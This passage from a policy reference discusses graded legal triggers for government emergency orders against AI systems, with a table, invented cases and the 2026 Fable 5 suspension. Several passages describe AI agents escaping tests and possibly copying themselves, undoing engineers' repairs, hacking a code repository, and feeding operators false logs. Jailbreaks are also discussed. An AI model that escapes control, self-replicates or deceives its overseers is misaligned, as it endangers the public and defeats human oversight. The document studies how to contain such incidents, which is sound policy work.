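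Weighing an emergency order's benefits against its harms does not account for rights. A court may have to overturn an order that denied a company a fair hearing, even if the order did more good than harm. The developer and its users also bear the burden of a precaution that protects everyone. Ackerman wants the state to compensate innocent people whom it detains in an emergency. Compensating developers for needless suspensions would make ministers take the resulting losses seriously, though it would be hard to defend if a developer's carelessness had caused the alarm.

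### How far the German comparison holds

Germany's threshold is high mainly because a state of defence makes all the emergency laws applicable at once. That reason does not apply to a narrow order against one company. A government could restrict one model, for certain users or for a few days, and leave parliament, the police and the armed forces as they were.

The two kinds of measure also need different evidence. An order against an AI system may rest on what the system could do next, even if no attack is under way. In that respect it is more like a product recall, in which the authorities withdraw a car with faulty brakes before anyone dies. But engineers can usually predict when brakes will fail, whereas predictions about an AI model are less reliable because its behaviour depends on who is using it and which tools it can reach.

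Ackerman's insistence on an actual attack would help with this if lawmakers adapted it to cover accidents. They could allow an emergency order only after a real incident, such as a break-in outside the test environment, and only with good reason to expect a much worse one. Officials would then have to point to something that had happened, not just to a secret forecast. But the first incident might already cause irreversible harm. Permanent testing and security rules are a better answer to that danger because they can work before any emergency.

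### Which arguments survive

The argument about ordinary crime still holds, since the police and better security can deal with most of the AI-enabled attacks seen so far. But a threshold can exclude these attacks without requiring a threat to the state's existence. It only has to be well above the harm that criminals regularly cause.

The fear of abuse is also justified, but a high threshold is a poor way to prevent abuse. It would not have restrained Erdoğan, and it may lead governments to use powers with fewer safeguards. Short time limits, narrow measures and independent review restrain a government even when the emergency is real.

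The argument from speed holds only for systems that someone can still control. A stronger objection to copying the German rule is that an attack might have no attacker. Even a lower threshold would not help in that case if the rule still required an armed attack.

An existential threshold remains reasonable for much more drastic measures, such as a government seizing data centres, stopping all AI development or running AI companies itself. These measures would give it control of services and information on which the whole country depends. A mistake could do lasting damage to democracy, and a court might be unable to reverse it in time.

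## How could graded triggers for AI emergencies be written?

Lawmakers could write several triggers, each allowing only measures that fit the danger. The scheme in this section is this reference's own illustration, not an existing law or proposal. Its four levels are reporting, restricting part of a model's use, suspending a whole model, and joint measures against several developers or data centres. The scheme would let a government act much earlier than an existential threshold would against an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control, but it would achieve little against an open-weight model that attackers had already downloaded.

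### Existing plans and scales

Researchers were planning for AI emergencies before the break-ins of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to sudden AI threats, and drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

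These plans rarely specify when an emergency begins. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

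Several researchers have since proposed scales. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence matters for emergency law because a fault that someone can end by closing a program needs no government order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* describes a framework with five severity levels, meant to help policymakers intervene before a risk escalates.

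*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches three classes of incident to countermeasures. The mildest measures isolate a single system. Stronger ones shut down parts of a network or deny an AI system computing power, and the strongest cut off electricity and halt industrial production, despite the catastrophic damage this would cause. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like those that stop trading on a stock exchange, and deliberate, authorised escalation for AI systems that resist control.

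Nobody has used these scales in a real AI emergency. American nuclear power stations, however, have used four emergency classes for decades: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Operators choose the class by comparing instrument readings and the state of the plant with a list agreed in advance, so they do not have to debate definitions during an accident. No instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is, so an AI scale would have to rely on observable events, such as a break-in or a failed service, and on forecasts, which are much less certain.

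### An illustrative scheme

| | Reporting | Restriction | Suspension | Joint measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure** | Developer reports within 24 hours and preserves weights, logs and test records | Switch off one capability or cut off one group of customers | Take one model out of use, including inside the company | Orders to several developers or data centres |
| **Threshold** | An AI system helps disrupt an essential service, breaks into outside systems unprompted or evades its developer's controls | A reportable incident, plus a danger of death, serious injury or loss of an essential service | A reportable incident, plus a danger of at least 10 deaths or of 100,000 people losing an essential service for over a day | A threat to the organised life of the whole country, to which several AI systems or sites are contributing |
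| **Standard of proof** | Reasonable suspicion | Reasonable grounds, set out in writing | Incident probably happened; independent experts find the danger credible | Clear evidence of the threat and of the AI systems' part in it |
| **Decider** | None needed; the duty is automatic | Independent AI regulator | Minister, on the regulator's written advice | Cabinet |
| **Maximum duration** | Six months for preserving records | 7 days | 14 days | 7 days |
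| **Renewal vote** | None; a judge can extend the duty | Parliamentary committee, by simple majority, for 14 days at a time | Parliament, by simple majority for 30 days, then by 60 per cent | Parliament, by simple majority for 30 days, then by 60, 70 and 80 per cent |
| **Court review** | On request | Within five days, on request | Within five days, automatically | Within 48 hours, automatically |
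| **Compensation** | None | Direct losses, if a court finds the order unjustified | Direct losses, if the danger proves unfounded and the developer was not careless | Direct losses in every case, except for a developer at fault |

Every order must also be likely to reduce the danger, and it may be issued only if no milder measure would be enough. Attacks that use the same AI system count together.

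Reporting is ordinary regulation, but the other levels depend on the evidence it produces. The threshold for joint measures comes from the European Convention on Human Rights rather than Article 115a of the Basic Law, so nobody has to prove armed force or identify an attacker.

The figure of ten deaths comes from Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. The bill's alternative threshold is $100 million in economic damage, a tenth of California's figure. The scheme has no financial threshold, because a theft like the one from Binance could reach one without endangering lives or essential services. The figure of 100,000 people is arbitrary, and lawmakers would have to choose their own.

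Standards of proof are stricter for past events than for forecasts, which are less certain. Reasonable grounds are enough for a restriction, because a measure with few downsides can be worthwhile even when the danger is fairly unlikely.

Lieu would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a serious incident. The secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The measures could range from suspending one account to shutting down the system. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

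A British proposal gives Parliament a larger role. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let a minister order a shutdown if they had "reasonable grounds" to believe that an AI-related compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. The High Court could cancel requirements imposed to enforce the shutdown, or order compensation.

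Neither text sets an expiry date for an order, so the scheme takes its time limits and the rising majorities needed for renewal from Ackerman. The first renewal needs only a simple majority, so a minority large enough to block a state of defence in Germany could not end the measures within days. The five-day limit for court review follows the American rule on urgent workplace dangers.

Some companies can already impose very narrow restrictions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. Lieu also lists slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving users to an earlier version. These options make it easier to insist that a government try something short of suspension.

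### Four invented cases

The following cases compare the scheme with a purely existential threshold. Under that threshold, a government could not issue emergency orders against an AI system until the state's existence was in danger, but could then issue any order it liked. Ordinary criminal law and existing reporting duties would apply under both the scheme and the threshold.

**Ransomware at one utility.** A gang uses a commercial AI model to encrypt a water company's billing system. Water still reaches all 400,000 customers, but the gang has also stolen passwords for the pumps. Under the scheme, the developer would have to report the incident and preserve records of the gang's sessions. If it did not close the gang's accounts, the regulator could order it to. A suspension would be unlawful because closing the accounts would achieve the same result. Under the existential threshold, the police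 would have to rely on a warrant or the developer's cooperation. Since most developers would probably close the accounts anyway, the two rules would differ little in practice.

**Hundreds of small attacks.** Suppose criminals use one open-weight model to attack 600 businesses, which lose €50,000 each, or €30 million in all. Forty of the victims are medical practices, and some patients miss urgent treatment. Counted together, the attacks could meet the threshold for a restriction. But if 450 of them came from copies on the criminals' own computers, an order to companies that host the model could affect at most the other 150, and those attackers could download it too. The order would therefore probably fail the condition that it must reduce the danger. Neither rule would help much here, and the government should instead help the victims and get the flaws fixed.

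**A developer's agent in outside systems.** During a test, an agent breaks into three companies, one of which analyses blood samples for hospitals serving two million people. The developer stops the test but cannot say whether the agent has copied itself. The developer would have to report the incident within 24 hours, and the regulator could ban further tests with internet access. If the laboratory's service was in danger and the developer could not rule out that copies were still running on the laboratory's computers, a minister could suspend the model, even if the developer had never released it. Under the existential threshold, the government would have to wait until the damage spread across the country.

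A similar real case led to the bill in Congress. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked a major code repository. Yet the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a court might find that an escaped agent had left the test, but a developer could argue that it was still part of it. The scheme avoids this dispute by applying wherever an agent enters someone else's system.

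**A national failure of power and payments.** Electricity and card payments fail nationwide, and after five days the government is losing contact with local authorities. AI agents running on two companies' models in three data centres keep undoing the engineers' repairs. Both rules now allow orders against all of them. But under the scheme, the regulator could have restricted the models days earlier, when the agents first locked operators out of a regional grid.

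If the agents had instead finished their work on the first day, shutting down the models would not restore power or payments, and the engineers might be using the same models for repairs. The scheme would therefore forbid the shutdown order, though a purely existential threshold would allow it. The government would still need its ordinary emergency powers to distribute fuel and food.

| Case | Graded scheme | Purely existential threshold |
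|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at one utility | Reporting, and a restriction if the developer does not act | No emergency order |
| Hundreds of small attacks with an open-weight model | Probably no order, because it would not help | No emergency order |
| Developer's agent in outside systems | Reporting and restriction; suspension if copies may be running | No emergency order |
| National failure of power and payments | Restriction early, joint measures later, but only if they help | Any order, once the state is in danger |

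### The suspension of June 2026

The US government's export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models is the closest real test of a suspension. Anthropic released the models on 9 June 2026 and received the order three days later. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It cut off all users because it could not tell in real time which were foreign nationals.

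Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but criticises the lack of any standard for such orders, and wants Congress to create one.

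The scheme would not have allowed this suspension on the facts Anthropic described, because nobody had reported a harmful incident. The suspension would probably have failed the usefulness condition too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration. If Sacks was right about the danger, however, the government would have had to rely on permanent testing rules or wait for someone to use the weapon.

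A common measure of severity would have helped both sides. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting one for jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They propose scoring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use the first score to judge whether restricting one model would make any difference.

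The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Under the scheme's 14-day limit, the legislature would have had to vote by 26 June or let the order lapse.

### Evidence that only one side can see

Regulators need the developer's records, but developers delete data. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it required customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, but an intruder may have been in a network for much longer. The duty to preserve records from the moment of suspicion would stop further deletion. Once a company is under an order, Lieu would also require it to preserve the model's weights and operating data, and would let officials inspect its premises.

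Preserved records can still be wrong. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations while feeding its operator false logs for weeks. Investigators should therefore compare the developer's records with those of cloud providers and victims. A company that never looks for problems will have nothing to report, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, as Somani and colleagues recommend. The British government proposed an amendment on 19 October to help it establish how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

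Governments hold evidence back too. The June letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order either. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that British ministers want to go further, with the power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order, which would make it hard for the supplier to learn of the order and challenge it.

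A partial remedy is to give the developer written reasons and show the secret evidence to a judge and a security-cleared lawyer acting in the developer's interests. British courts already use such lawyers, known as special advocates. They usually cannot discuss the secret material with the person they represent, so they may miss a technical error that the developer's engineers would spot.

### Copies that nobody can recall

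No known remedy is effective against weights that people have already downloaded, because private copies keep working even if websites and hosting companies remove theirs. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run one to be smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

Special hardware might help in future. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. Such licensing would not affect chips people already own, and it would give whoever issued the licences great power over computing in general. For models already in circulation, fixing software flaws quickly is more useful than any emergency order.

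A developer may also be unable to stop a model whose weights it never published, if a customer or an escaped agent is running a copy elsewhere. The next step would be to shut down the data centre running the copy or disconnect it from the internet, and the last would be to cut its power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Even if the power were cut, backup generators might keep the site running, as on-site power did in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection.

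Preparation is the best available remedy where officials can locate the site, but neither drills nor legal powers will stop the copy if nobody knows where it is running. Sobel would require data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain secure channels to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Officials need practice too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis.

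### Developers in another country

Most governments would be dealing with a foreign developer. In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, arguing that blocking a model at home would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). This objection is strong when attackers are abroad, but weaker when a British hospital has given a faulty agent access to its computers, because a domestic order could end that access.

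Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause proposed in October would let the British government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A company with no staff or property in Britain might refuse. Ministers could then use the supplier powers to stop British companies from buying its services, but the model would keep running abroad.

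Only an AI developer's home government can reliably make the developer suspend a model everywhere. Agreements between governments could set out when to request a suspension and what evidence to share. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes eight criteria that could serve as a starting point and tests them against real incidents.

The reverse problem arises when a government suspends a domestic model on which other countries depend. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the French politician Bruno Retailleau, who warned after the June order that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". The scheme lets foreign customers go to court and claim compensation, but it cannot give their governments a vote, so those governments would need alternative suppliers.

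### Defenders who lose the same model

Suspending a model takes it away from the people who use it to find and fix security flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity professionals protested the June order in an open letter, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so attackers would soon have similar tools while defenders went without.

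The US government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of vetted American organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a release to specific trusted partners. Under the scheme, the regulator should approve a similar list in advance, with foreign organisations on it, so that hospitals, utilities and security firms keep their access from the first hour. These organisations would lose access only if the model was acting outside human control, because a trusted user cannot make such a model safe.

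Other customers could fall back on an earlier model, though some would still lose money. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to the Anthropic models, sued the US government over the disruption, HSF Kramer reports. Compensation would help such companies, but it would not undo an attack that a defender failed to stop because they lacked the right tool.

### Orders that never quite end

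Requiring a larger majority for each renewal should make it harder to renew an emergency endlessly, as the United States has done with its cyber emergency. The scheme should also bar a government from issuing a new order on the same facts after an old one has lapsed.

Governments can also make temporary measures permanent by bargaining over how they end. Before the June order was lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. It also promised the government early access to future models, dedicated research teams and substantial computing power. These commitments may be sensible, and some built on earlier cooperation, but they have little to do with one jailbreak. A company losing customers every day is in a poor position to refuse. The remedy is to publish any conditions for lifting an order, limit them to the danger that justified it and leave everything else to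 ordinary legislation.

Strict time limits risk ending containment too early. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns the emergency to its starting point, and an AI system that resists control might leave dormant copies behind. If 41 per cent of a parliament voted against a second renewal, a dangerous model could lawfully return to service. Ordinary safety law would therefore have to require the developer to show that the model was safe before restarting it. Such a rule could keep a model out of use indefinitely, so the developer would need a right to challenge it in court.
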